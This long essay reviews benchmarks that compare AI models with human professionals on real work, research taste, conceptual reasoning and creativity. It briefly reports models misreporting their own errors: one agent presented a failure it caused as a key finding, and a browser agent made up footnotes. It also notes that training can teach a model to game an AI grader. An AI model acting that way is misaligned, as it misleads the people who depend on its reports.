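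The gap is less impressive than it looks, because the people who wrote those 33 answers had also written the questions and the checklists. They covered 94.9% of the points on their own checklists, while Fable 5 covered 61.9% on the full set. An experienced executive seeing a question for the first time would probably miss some of those points too. On the general quality scores, the humans led by only 4.33 to 4.14.

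The rewriting may have made this worse. An expert could get past the filter by writing a question that required better judgement, or by adding points to the checklist that nobody else would think of. Arnal and colleagues sensibly rejected questions that revealed the checklist, but this made such points even harder to guess.

The preference rankings are better evidence in favor of the human experts. Graders put the human answer ahead of all six models' answers in 74% of their rankings, and they could do so for reasons not on the checklist. But they had just used the checklist to grade the same answers, which probably influenced their rankings. They also often disagreed. The correlation between two graders' rankings of the same answers was only 0.34, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

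### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI's tests began in February 2026, when the researcher Anson Ho tried to hand three pieces of his own work to AI systems. Claude Code built a working web page for an economic model, but many of the page's predictions were far from the real model's. Claude Opus 4.5 drafted an article, but after about forty comments it still had so many small errors that Ho would rather have started again. ChatGPT Atlas, an AI web browser, copied an article into Epoch's newsletter but made up the footnotes. Ho gave AI even odds of managing each task by a certain date, which ranged from late 2027 to early 2029 depending on the task.

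#### The October and November results

In October, Hong and colleagues reported a larger test with six models. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, it had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Staff graded the work by hand against the standard they would apply to a colleague's.

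Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place, each meeting 65% of the criteria. The open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, struggled even with clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis.

Most of the interesting failures were in judgement. In one pilot experiment, Astra had to test other models and set too low a limit on how much text they could produce, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra reported this as a key finding about what the models could do, although it had caused the problem itself. In the design test, Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's style but still put far too much into its graph, while a staff designer produced a clean and simple one.

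Epoch repeated the exercise in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six recent models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models matched the standard of a contractor when analysing a data centre.

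In the research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas and tended to stick with their first attempt. They were also poor at identifying which findings mattered, and they rated their own output above better work by people. This bias is a serious weakness in an agent that works alone, because the agent has to recognise bad work before it can improve it. It is also a reason not to use models as graders.

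The 17-point gap between the two leaders is large, but the samples are small. Suppose, as an illustration, that a model's score on a task typically varies by 20 points between attempts, and that each model tries 11 tasks once. The standard error of the difference between two models' averages is then

$$\sqrt{2}\times\frac{20}{\sqrt{11}} \approx 8.5 \text{ points}.$$

A gap of 17 points is about twice that, so it is probably real, though a different set of tasks could easily make it much smaller or larger.

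#### Why 65% is still a failed task

A model that scores 65% may have done less than 65% of the work because, as Hong and colleagues point out, it may be meeting the easier criteria. In research planning, for instance, models can suggest promising directions but have trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

In a hypothetical example, a task takes an employee ten hours, and the 35% of criteria that the model misses account for six of those hours. If the employee also needs two hours to check the model's draft for mistakes, using the model saves only two hours. If checking takes more than four hours, using the model takes longer than doing the task without it.

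This helps to explain why rising scores can have little visible effect at first. Someone has to read everything a model produces until it reliably meets the full standard. After that, the person can hand over the whole task, so the last few points of improvement may save more time than the previous thirty.

#### What happens when solved tasks disappear

Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 succeeded at it, and Epoch now partly automates that task. Dropping it has little effect on the average. If 11 tasks average 65% and a twelfth scores 100%, the average of all 12 is about 68%. The omission has a much larger effect on the finding that no model met the standard on any task, since Fable 5.1 would probably have met the standard on the chart task.

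The effect grows if the rule stays in place. Imagine a test with ten tasks, whose designers drop each task once a model can do it reliably. Each new generation of models masters two more:

| Generation | Original tasks mastered | Tasks still in the test | Tasks in the test that models have mastered |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 of 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Second | 4 of 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Third | 6 of 10 | 4 | 0 |
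| Fourth | 8 of 10 | 2 | 0 |

The models take over most of the work, but anyone who reads only the last column will conclude that they have made no progress. The average score on the remaining tasks may rise, but more slowly than the average on the original ten, because each removed task had a perfect or near-perfect score. If the designers replace the old tasks with harder ones, the average could fall.

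Hong and colleagues disclose that they dropped the chart task. Designers who follow this rule would also need to publish a running count of retired tasks to show how much of the work models can do.

### The selection rules and results together

| Benchmark | Where the tasks came from | Scoring | Human reference | Best results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks by professionals in 44 mostly digital occupations, chosen by sector and total wages | Blind ranking | A professional's work on the same task | 47.6% wins or ties at launch (Claude Opus 4.1); parity by February 2026 (GPT-5.2) |
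| Remote Labor Index | 240 completed freelance projects | Share at least as good as the person's | The freelancer's work | 2.5% at launch; 15.8% in July 2026 (Claude Fable 5) |
| Agents' Last Exam | Over 1,500 tasks by experts in 55 occupations | Share passed | None in the score | 26.2% in June 2026 (GPT-5.5); since beaten by GPT-6 Astra |
| GDPx | 206 tasks in 11 fields where frontier AI should be most valuable | Task score, with no partial credit in law and finance | None in the score | 12% at launch (Claude Opus 5.5); 19.3% in late November 2026 (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
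| EuroExec | 413 questions by 47 experts, rewritten until a small model scored 60% or less | Share "solved" | 92.4%, by the questions' own authors | 56.9% in August 2026 (Claude Fable 5) |
| Epoch AI's work tests | 11 tasks from its staff's work in October, without a chart task that a model could do | Share of criteria met | The standard for an employee, 100% | 65% in October 2026 (Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra); 82% in November (Claude Fable 5.2) |

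### How much of the spread comes from the scoring?

The percentages in the last column measure different things, so part of the spread would remain even if all six benchmarks used the same tasks. EuroExec's graders, for example, scored the same answers in several ways. Fable 5's answer ranked first among the six models on 49.5% of the questions, and its answers covered 61.9% of the checklist on average. Mistral Large, the weakest model, scored 5.7% and 37.8%. Fable 5's score is therefore nearly nine times Mistral Large's on the first measure but less than twice as high on the second.

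All-or-nothing scoring has an even larger effect. If a task has $n$ criteria and the model independently meets each one with probability $p$, it meets them all with probability $p^n$. With ten criteria, a model that meets 65% of them completes about 1.3% of tasks, since $0.65^{10} \approx 0.013$. A model that meets 82% completes about 14%. In practice, failures tend to cluster on the harder tasks, so completion rates are usually higher than this, but a 17-point rise in the share of criteria met can still increase the share of tasks completed tenfold.

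Fable 5's 3% score on AA-Briefcase's office projects is an all-or-nothing figure of this kind. On 31 of the 91 projects, no model reached 50% even with partial credit, according to The Decoder.

Win rates have a different problem, because graders disagree. On GDPval, two human graders agreed 71% of the time. Suppose that one piece of work in each pair is truly better, and that each grader independently picks it with probability $q$. Then

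$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.71,$$

which gives $q \approx 0.82$. Now take a weak model whose work is truly better in only 10% of pairs. It would win

$$0.10 \times 0.82 + 0.90 \times 0.18 \approx 0.24$$

of the comparisons. Mistakes by graders pull every win rate toward 50%, so a weak model looks closer to the professionals than it is, and a model well ahead of them looks less impressive. A model that is really level with them still scores about 50%, so this wouldn't create a false appearance of parity.

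GPT-5.2 scored near 50% on GDPval, about level with professionals, but 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. Most of this difference must come from the tasks. GDPval has many documents and spreadsheets, while many of the Index's freelance projects involve 3D models, video or sound. Scoring explains little of the difference, because both benchmarks rely on people comparing a model's work with a professional's, and both count a tie as a success for the model in their launch figures. The Index's evaluators may have been stricter, since they asked what a paying client would accept, and GPT-5.2 may have had a weaker set-up there than later models, but neither seems likely to explain such a large gap.

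Stronger human competitors don't seem to explain the difference either. The freelance projects paid about $20 an hour on average, while the professionals in GDPval had 14 years' experience and often came from leading companies.

#### When a low pass rate is still useful

A model that usually fails can still save time if its failures are easy to spot. Suppose someone lets a model try first, spends $r$ hours checking the result, and does the job from scratch in $H$ hours if the result is unusable. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the expected time is $r + (1-p)H$. This is less than $H$ whenever

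$$p > \frac{r}{H}.$$

If checking the model's work on a seven-hour GDPval task takes an hour, the model needs to succeed only about one time in seven to be worth using. Fable 5, which succeeded on 15.8% of the freelance projects, would be worth using on an 11.5-hour job if checking took less than about 1.8 hours. These estimates ignore the cost of the model, which is up to $150 per project for Fable 5, and assume that the checker catches every failure. Catching failures can take some effort, as GPT-5.5's bathroom picture shows.

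### Do the samples understate or overstate the models?

These tests probably understate what models can do. An employee who has spent years at a company knows what the boss likes and why last year's attempt failed, while the model starts with a folder of files. GDPval and EuroExec also compare the model with people who wrote the task from their own experience and therefore knew more about the situation than the request revealed. Mercor's accountants, who lacked that background, did badly on tasks from their own profession.

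The models also get less feedback and information than people usually do. Epoch's agents had one attempt, whereas a person would normally show someone a draft. The models in EuroExec had no files or tools, but executives can look things up before deciding.

Small changes to the set-up can improve a model's work. Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its work carefully, including by viewing the finished pages as images. More than half of its PDF files had previously contained stray black squares. The new instructions eliminated them and raised GPT-5's win rate by 5 percentage points. Feedback from people isn't always enough, though, as Ho found with the article.

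The strongest reason to think the tests overstate the models' ability is that somebody has already worked out what needs doing. GDPval's requests contain all the necessary context, which real requests rarely do. When Patwardhan and colleagues supplied less of it, the models did worse. GDPval also leaves out tasks that depend on communication between people, proprietary software or extensive unwritten knowledge. The freelance projects are self-contained too, so the agent never deals with a client who changes the brief halfway through.

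Epoch AI argued in February that parity with professionals on GDPval had brought little economic change, so the benchmark must be missing something important. The lack of change is fairly weak evidence, because GPT-5.2 was only a couple of months old and companies can take years to reorganise around a new technology even when it works. Epoch's own tests are better evidence, because the models had the background information a new employee would have and still fell short on open-ended work.

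On a single task, a model with access to years of a company's files might do much better than its score suggests, while one that had to get the brief from three busy colleagues might do much worse. For whole jobs, the scores probably overstate the models' ability, because every sample leaves out the work that is hardest to turn into a task. Ho gives the example of Epoch's podcast. Even if a model became better than the staff at preparing questions, someone would still have to understand the guest's answers and ask good follow-up questions during the recording.

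## Do models fall behind when success cannot be checked quickly?

Writing code to pass a set of tests is a verifiable task, meaning that a person or a program can check the result quickly and reliably. A program can check in seconds whether the code passes, but nobody can say straight away whether a podcast host asked the right follow-up question.

Verifiability is a matter of degree. A lawyer can confirm in minutes that the cases cited in a brief exist, may need hours to judge whether the argument is sound, and might wait a year for the court's decision. Even code is only partly verifiable. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* mentions a METR finding that human reviewers would have rejected many code changes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark of software fixes.

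### Why checkable tasks count twice

Benchmarks contain many checkable tasks because these tasks are cheap to grade. Checkable tasks also play an outsized part in training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt receives a reward, and training makes the behaviour that earned high rewards more likely. This works best when a program can compute the reward. If a developer needs a million graded attempts, a program that costs a tenth of a cent per attempt can grade them all for $1,000. An expert who charges $100 an hour and needs an hour per attempt would cost $100 million. The developer could use another AI model as the grader, but the model in training may then learn to get high scores from the grader instead of doing the task well.

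Some evidence suggests that how quickly success can be checked affects what models are good at. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three measures, which are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to verify.

A gap between checkable and judged tasks could also come from how researchers select the tasks. Judged tasks tend to be longer and vaguer than checkable ones, and to depend more on background knowledge, so a model could do badly on them for reasons unrelated to checking. For example, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite. But METR's tasks were easier as well as more verifiable, so the comparison can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of verifiability.

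### Designing tests that METR would use

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, also covers tasks that people must grade by judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

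METR's employees considered none of the AI-made designs in the design task useful, yet METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Newsroom America doesn't define the bar. The most likely explanation for these seemingly contradictory results is that the bar is a lower standard than usefulness, such as basic competence. A sensible design might still not be worth building, for example because METR already has a similar test.

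The finding that no design was useful matters more to someone deciding whether to hand this work to a model today. METR's graded wording is better for measuring progress, because a count of useful designs would stay at zero while the designs improved from hopeless to nearly good enough. Neither result measures how far the models are behind people, since the article gives no usefulness rate for designs by human researchers, many of which would probably fail too.

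### Rating philosophical arguments

The philosophy task is very probably LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), which METR (2026) used in September to test Opus 5.5. Researchers now at the non-profit Redwood Research built it to measure reasoning on questions that have no accessible correct answer and no agreed method for finding one, such as whether people have free will.

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) deals with the lack of known correct answers by rating arguments instead of conclusions. Two philosophers who disagree about utilitarianism may still agree that a particular objection to it is weak.

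One item presents a supposed counterexample to the claim that nobody can derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". The three experts gave this critique an overall rating of 0 or close to it, because the premise only reports what someone believes. Another critique objects that the second premise makes a moral claim, since it implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The experts gave this critique an overall rating between 0.95 and 1. Claude Opus 4 mistakenly gave the first critique 0.9 for strength.

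The current version has 1,461 arguments against 560 short texts. Epoch AI explains that a model rates each argument, and the model's score is 100 times the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average. The researchers estimate that even an ideal model would score only about 85, because experts disagree with one another.

This is a demanding test of judgement, but the human ratings come mostly from one researcher, Emery Cooper, who rated all but 16 of the arguments. There are 2,140 ratings in total, so at least 782 arguments have only one. A high score therefore mainly measures agreement with Cooper, a careful philosopher who may sometimes be wrong.

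Models could also get a fair number of answers right by recognising a critique's style instead of judging its argument, because the researchers' own long critiques are almost always strong, while those written by models tend to be weak. However, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that simple extra training brings out an ability to evaluate such arguments, so part of the models' shortfall may come from how researchers use them.

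### Choosing which experiments to run

Research taste is the ability to pick good problems, design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests the last two on eight machine-learning problems, such as selecting training data for a language model.

The study separated taste from programming skill by dividing the work between two roles. The researcher, either a person or the model under test, described experiments in words, and a coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 carried them out and reported back. People and models had the same coding agent and 40 hours each on one high-end chip, to use within 120 hours of clock time.

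The 24 human experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They were paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the relevant field before starting. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the models were compared with the best human attempt.

The main measure, the compute multiplier, compares how much computing time a model and the best expert need to reach the same score. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so on average it needed less than half the expert's computing time. A run cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

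This human baseline is strong because it comes from the best of about three people, while the model's figure averages six attempts per problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the experts are equally skilled on average but their efficiency on a given problem typically varies by a factor of two. The best of three would then be about 1.8 times as efficient as a typical expert, so a model 2.3 times as efficient as the best would be about 4 times as efficient as a typical expert.

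#### Faster, but how much better?

The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Their final scores relative to the expert's have doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear acceleration.

These trends can differ because progress on a problem usually slows down, so the last small improvements take a lot of computing time. For example, a model might match the expert's final score after 20 hours and end 5% above it, while its successor matches that score after 10 hours and ends 10% above it. The multiplier would double from 2 to 4, but the final result would be less than 5% better. The multiplier is more relevant to how fast AI research could go, and the final score to how good the results would be.

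Even the leading models had weaknesses. The strongest human participants first repeated the same experiment to measure how much its results varied, and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely to mistake luck for progress. GPT-6 Astra made a related mistake in Epoch AI's tests when it reported a problem with its own set-up as a finding.

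#### Taking the score away

Although TasteVal tests judgement, it is a verifiable benchmark. Scoring typically takes less than 10 minutes, and the researcher gets a reliable practice score for each solution. To see how much this feedback helps, Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four problems in which the researcher got no practice scores and didn't know exactly how the final score would be calculated.

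The multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Opus 4.5. With only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant. But this comes closest to comparing the same task with and without a quick check, and it suggests that losing the check can roughly halve a model's efficiency. It doesn't show that models fall behind people, because no experts tried the harder versions, and their efficiency might have dropped just as much.

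### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

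The benchmark contains 92 pairs of these proposals. For each pair, the correct answer is the preference of one researcher who was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the correct answer 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. The 77% comes from comparing the correct answers with scores given by researchers who hadn't discussed the proposals with the person who set the answer, rather than from having people take the test.

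The models' results are hard to tell from guessing. If a model guesses on 92 independent pairs, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{92}} \approx 5.2 \text{ points}.$$

Fable 5's score of 60% is about 1.9 standard errors above chance, which would suggest some real ability if Fable 5 were the only model tested. But the chart in the paper shows 19 models, and if all 19 guessed independently, the best would score about 60% on average. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, which is some evidence of real ability, but the difference is only about 11 pairs.

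The weakest model scored about 41%. A score below chance can be bad luck, or it can mean that a model consistently favors something experts don't. Baig and colleagues found one such tendency in the models, which put too much weight on how well each proposal answered a question about safety research, despite instructions not to. On 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points, or about three pairs.

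The experts' 77% also depends heavily on which pairs the researchers kept. Before the discussion and filtering, experts agreed with one another 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Time pressure may explain part of the low agreement. A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the models had not had enough time or information either.

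### Why tests of research taste disagree

Claude Opus 5 did about as well as the best human attempts on the four TasteVal problems with practice scores, but its result on TASTE was statistically indistinguishable from chance.

One reason is that the benchmarks cover different parts of research. TasteVal gives the researcher a problem and many rounds of experiments to learn from. Someone judging a proposal in TASTE must decide in advance whether the problem is worth solving and whether the plan is likely to work. A model could be good at improving a solution but poor at choosing a problem.

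The benchmarks also define success differently. TasteVal measures it by experimental results, so a model can win with an idea that every expert would have rejected. TASTE measures it by expert opinion, and nobody ran the proposed research to find out which proposal was better. A model with better judgement than the experts would therefore lose points whenever it disagreed with them.

The reasoning used earlier for GDPval's graders shows roughly how much this could matter. If one proposal in each pair really is better and experts make independent mistakes, 77% agreement means that each expert is right about 87% of the time, so a model with perfect judgement would score only about 87%. On the original, unfiltered preferences, where agreement was 53%, the same model would score about 62%. If the experts share a prejudice, such as favouring a fashionable method, it would score even lower.

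Expert opinion is still useful. TASTE measures whether a model could stand in for an experienced colleague who comments on proposals, and a model that scores near chance could not. For many questions in AI safety, expert opinion is also the only measure available, because the outcome depends on AI systems that don't exist yet.

Other stand-ins for the outcome also have problems. *TastyBench* measures taste by testing whether a model can predict which papers will gain citations fastest. Models did badly at this too, but the researchers suspect that citations are a flawed measure. People often cite a paper for reasons other than its quality.

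### Is being worse the same as improving slowly?

Todd (2026) argues in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* that people who expect judgement to hold AI back are confusing how good models are with how fast they are improving. For example, a model that scores 20 points below experts on a task graded by judgement will catch up in two years if it gains 10 points a year, but will take ten years if it gains 2.

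Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, thinks models are only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to verify. In Todd's view, the usual training methods still work when checking is slow, though they take longer, and skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to others. Todd accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average, but expects four more years of current trends to produce AI that is superhuman at many tasks that are hard to verify.

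LMCA gives this argument its clearest support. Todd projects from the trend since 2023 that models will match human experts at rating arguments in the first half of 2028. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, August 2026) loosely estimated that LMCA would start to saturate in about a year, which is earlier still. The index combines LMCA with a test of logical consistency and a test of decision theory. Scores on the index have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and Claude Opus 5 had reached 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of 91.

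Parity on LMCA would mean that a model agrees with the expert ratings about as well as another expert does. It wouldn't show that the model could come up with important new arguments, since the score measures only how well it judges arguments. Progress could also slow near the ceiling, because the arguments that models still misjudge are presumably the hardest ones.

METR's design task also fits Todd's argument. The designs went from clearly below the bar to borderline above it in a year, which is substantial progress even if they are still not useful. In law, Todd points to Harvey LAB, a benchmark of realistic legal tasks. GPT-5.4 completed none of the tasks in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. Those results cover only eight months, but they suggest that progress outside programming and mathematics has not stalled.

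TasteVal supports Todd's argument less than Todd suggests, because its solutions are quick to score and final scores have improved much more slowly than efficiency. The versions without practice scores are more relevant. Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 lost a similar proportion of their efficiency on these, so Opus 5's lead was about as large without the quick check as with it. Todd would predict this result, but the evidence is limited to two models and four problems.

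The main evidence on the other side is TASTE, on which models released between October 2025 and August 2026 show no clear improvement. Todd could reply that ability may build up before it becomes visible, a possibility *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* also raises. That is plausible, but it would fit almost any flat result, so it is not by itself a reason to expect a jump.

The test's small size is a better reason not to read too much into the flat scores. With 92 pairs, a real improvement of five points would usually be indistinguishable from noise. Matt Putz, a researcher at METR, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America. More data would help with TASTE, at least. With 1,000 independent pairs, the standard error would be about 1.6 points, giving a reasonable chance of detecting a five-point gain from one model to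 the next.

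## Can creativity and innovation be defined well enough to measure?

A larger sample would make a test like TASTE more precise, because its designers had already decided what to count. Tests of creativity have a more basic problem, because two careful researchers can score the same story for creativity and mean different things by "creativity".

Most psychologists use what Runco and Jaeger described in 2012 as the standard definition of creativity, which requires something to be both original and effective. Both are needed because a random string of letters can be original and a copy of someone else's poem can be effective, though neither is creative. In *Analyzing Ambiguity in the Standard Definition of Creativity*, Colin (2017) points out that the definition leaves a lot open, since an idea can be original only compared with some group or history and effective only by some standard. Runco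 and Jaeger themselves noted that the definition doesn't settle who should judge.

Colin gives the example of Betty, a New Caledonian crow that made a tool to reach some food. Betty had never made such a tool or seen another crow make one, and the tool worked, so it was creative relative to Betty's own experience and needs. When critics call Van Gogh creative, they compare the paintings with the history of art and judge them by the taste of a later century. Both cases fit the definition, but putting them on the same scale would make little sense.

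Some researchers add surprise as a third requirement for creativity. Simonton (2012), in *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, borrows it from patent law. A case for a newly released phone is new and useful, but it isn't surprising, because any maker of phone cases would have thought of it.

### New to whom?

In *Computer Models of Creativity*, Boden (2009) distinguishes two meanings of "new". A psychologically creative idea is new to the person who has it, while a historically creative idea has never occurred to anyone before. A child who works out alone that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees has been creative only in the psychological sense.

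It is hard to tell whether an idea is new to a language model, because its training data may contain something similar and outsiders usually can't search that data. Testing whether an idea is new in history is easier because researchers can search published work, although finding nothing doesn't prove that nobody had the idea.

Boden also describes three ways of reaching a new idea:

- Combination joins familiar ideas, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump.
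- Exploration finds something new within an accepted style or theory, such as another piece in an established style of music.
- Transformation changes the rules of the style or theory. If all organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms, benzene can't be a ring, so Friedrich von Kekulé had to drop that rule to propose that it was one.

No sharp line separates exploration from transformation. Even a trivial change to the rules permits something that was impossible before, so somebody has to judge whether the change is deep enough to count as transformation. According to Boden, most of what leading artists and scientists do is exploration, but psychologists' experiments on creativity almost always study combination.

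### Who decides, and when?

In *Creativity and the Evolution of Culture* (1997), Csikszentmihalyi argued that an idea becomes creative only when a field accepts it. A field is the people who decide what enters a discipline, such as the few leading professors whose opinion was enough to certify Einstein's ideas. On this view, Van Gogh's paintings were merely original until later critics and collectors came to value them. Boden instead writes that people recognised Van Gogh's value late, which implies that it existed before they recognised it.

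This disagreement affects what an expert rating means. If a work is creative because the field judges it so, a panel that scores a painting low today is right today, even if a panel in 2080 scores it high. If the field only recognises creativity that is already there, today's panel may be wrong, and nobody can yet tell by how much. Csikszentmihalyi dismissed the question of whether Van Gogh would have been creative without recognition, calling it "too metaphysical", but a researcher who relies on expert ratings still has to decide whether they could be mistaken.

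Csikszentmihalyi's own research shows a drawback of letting the field decide what counts as creative. In a long-term study of art students, the women showed at least as much creative potential as the men. Twenty years later, several of the men had achieved outstanding recognition, but none of the women had. Csikszentmihalyi concluded that external factors had held the women back, but a measure based on recognition would rate them as lacking creativity.

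Innovation has a more practical definition. The OECD's *Oslo Manual 2018*, a guide to collecting statistics on innovation, requires that a new idea or invention be put into use. It defines a business innovation as a new or improved product or process that differs significantly from the firm's previous ones and that the firm has brought to market or started using. A bakery that starts delivering bread could therefore count as innovating even if its rivals have delivered for years. A brilliant drug design that nobody puts into use doesn't count. By this definition, a model that only suggests ideas can't innovate without a person or organisation to carry them out.

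### Measuring the distance between words

The Divergent Association Task is one of the simplest creativity tests. It measures one part of divergent thinking, which means producing many different ideas in response to an open prompt. Olson, Nahas and colleagues (2021), in *Naming unrelated words predicts creativity*, asked 8,914 people to name ten words as different from each other as possible. An algorithm then estimated how far apart the words were in meaning.

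To do this, the algorithm represents each word as a list of numbers, based on how people use the word in a large body of text. The list can be treated as an arrow, and words used in similar ways have arrows that point in similar directions. If the angle between two arrows is $\theta$, the distance between the words is

$$d = 1 - \cos\theta.$$

*The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "coffee", which has a distance of 0.46 from "drink" and 0.93 from "write".

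Suppose that someone names only three words: cat, dog and thimble. With invented distances of 0.35 for cat and dog, 0.90 for cat and thimble, and 0.88 for dog and thimble, the average is

$$\frac{0.35 + 0.90 + 0.88}{3} = 0.71.$$

Replacing "dog" with "justice" might give distances of 0.90, 0.94 and 0.95, which would raise the average to 0.93.

The test is quick, and its scoring doesn't depend on a rater's mood. According to Medical Xpress' *People who are more creative can think of ideas with greater 'distances'* (2021), the test's scores correlate with established creativity measures at least as strongly as those measures correlate with each other. But Olson said it measures "only a sliver of one type of creativity".

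The test doesn't measure effectiveness. A program that picked nouns at random from a dictionary would probably score very well, and nobody would call it creative. As with a licensing exam, a high score can be evidence of a person's other abilities but not of a language model's. So when Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues (2024) report that models can beat the average person on this task, their finding applies only to naming words that are far apart in meaning.

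### Rating unusual uses

In the Alternate Uses Task, participants think of new uses for a common object. Domanti and colleagues studied answers from 81 psychology students, who had three minutes per object to come up with uses for a shoe and a fork. One student suggested using the fork as a bridge for ants in an anthill.

Researchers can count the ideas, count the categories they fall into, or measure how detailed they are, but they most often rate originality. In this study, two trained raters scored each idea from 1 to 5 based on how rare it was among the answers, how far it was from what people commonly think of, and how clever it was. They did not consider usefulness, so an idea such as a bridge for ants could score well even if ants would not use it.

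Rarity also depends on who else takes the test. The raters scored a mixed pool of 1,265 ideas from students and 3,548 from ChatGPT-4o. If the model often suggested making a shoe into a plant pot, the same idea from a student would look less original than it would in a pool of only students' ideas.

The two raters agreed closely, with a reliability of 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But about 94% of the scores were a 2, so the ratings barely separated most of the ideas.

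### Asking a panel of experts

In 1982, the psychologist Teresa Amabile proposed the consensual assessment technique, a method for measuring the creativity of finished products such as stories, drawings and inventions. Experts rate a set of works independently, using their own sense of what is creative. If their ratings agree well enough, the researchers average them.

Averaging experts' ratings of a set of works lets researchers study creativity without first settling on a definition, and the experts can reward qualities that nobody thought to put in a rubric. But the average reflects the taste of one panel at one time. Judges also rate the works relative to one another, so a 7 in one study may not mean the same as a 7 in another.

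In *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should not treat all disagreement among experts as error. They asked 28 creative professionals to judge AI-made advertising images, brand images, product videos, web pages and desktop apps. The benchmark's roughly 15,000 judgements consist of 5,940 choices between two outputs, 5,940 ratings and 3,675 written comments.

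The professionals agreed most about things they could check, such as whether text was readable. They consistently agreed more about whether an output followed the prompt than about how good it looked. One reviewer found an advertising image "editorial and stylish", while another thought it looked cheap.

Agreement also changed during the design process. Hopkins and colleagues measured it with Kendall's W, which is 0 when rankings show no agreement and 1 when they are identical.

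| Type of work | First ideas | Mock-up | Final refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising images | 0.345 | 0.436 | 0.549 |
| Web pages | 0.484 | 0.293 | 0.333 |

For advertising images, more of the comments on later versions were about checkable details. Typography came up in 3% of comments on first ideas and about 34% of those on final versions. For web pages, every model's final version worked, so the professionals chose mostly by taste. If the web page pattern is general, graders will agree less as models improve, and win rates between good models will depend more on who the graders are.

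The evidence is only suggestive. About five people judged each type of work, and their agreement was low even where the argument depends on high agreement. The paper reports 60 agreement scores, each for one model at one stage, on a scale where 0 is chance. Only four exceed 0.5, and twelve are negative. Hopkins and colleagues acknowledge that the split between objective and subjective criteria isn't clean. The benchmark comes from Contra, a company that connects creative professionals with AI developers who want to train models on human taste, so Contra has a commercial interest in showing that such taste matters.

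### Can models replace the raters?

Expert panels are slow and expensive, so many researchers now ask a language model to rate the work. Addis, Attanasi and colleagues (2026) make the best case for this in *Evaluating creative work with artificial intelligence*. They had ChatGPT rate drawings, mathematical solutions and stories by people who work in creative industries, and compared its scores with those of four human judges. When they added ChatGPT to the panel, the panel's reliability stayed within the range usual for human experts, even with the least consistent of ChatGPT's 20 runs.

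This test is easy to pass, because adding any rater makes the panel larger. If $k$ raters correlate with one another at $r$ on average, a standard formula for the reliability of their combined score is

$$\frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}.$$

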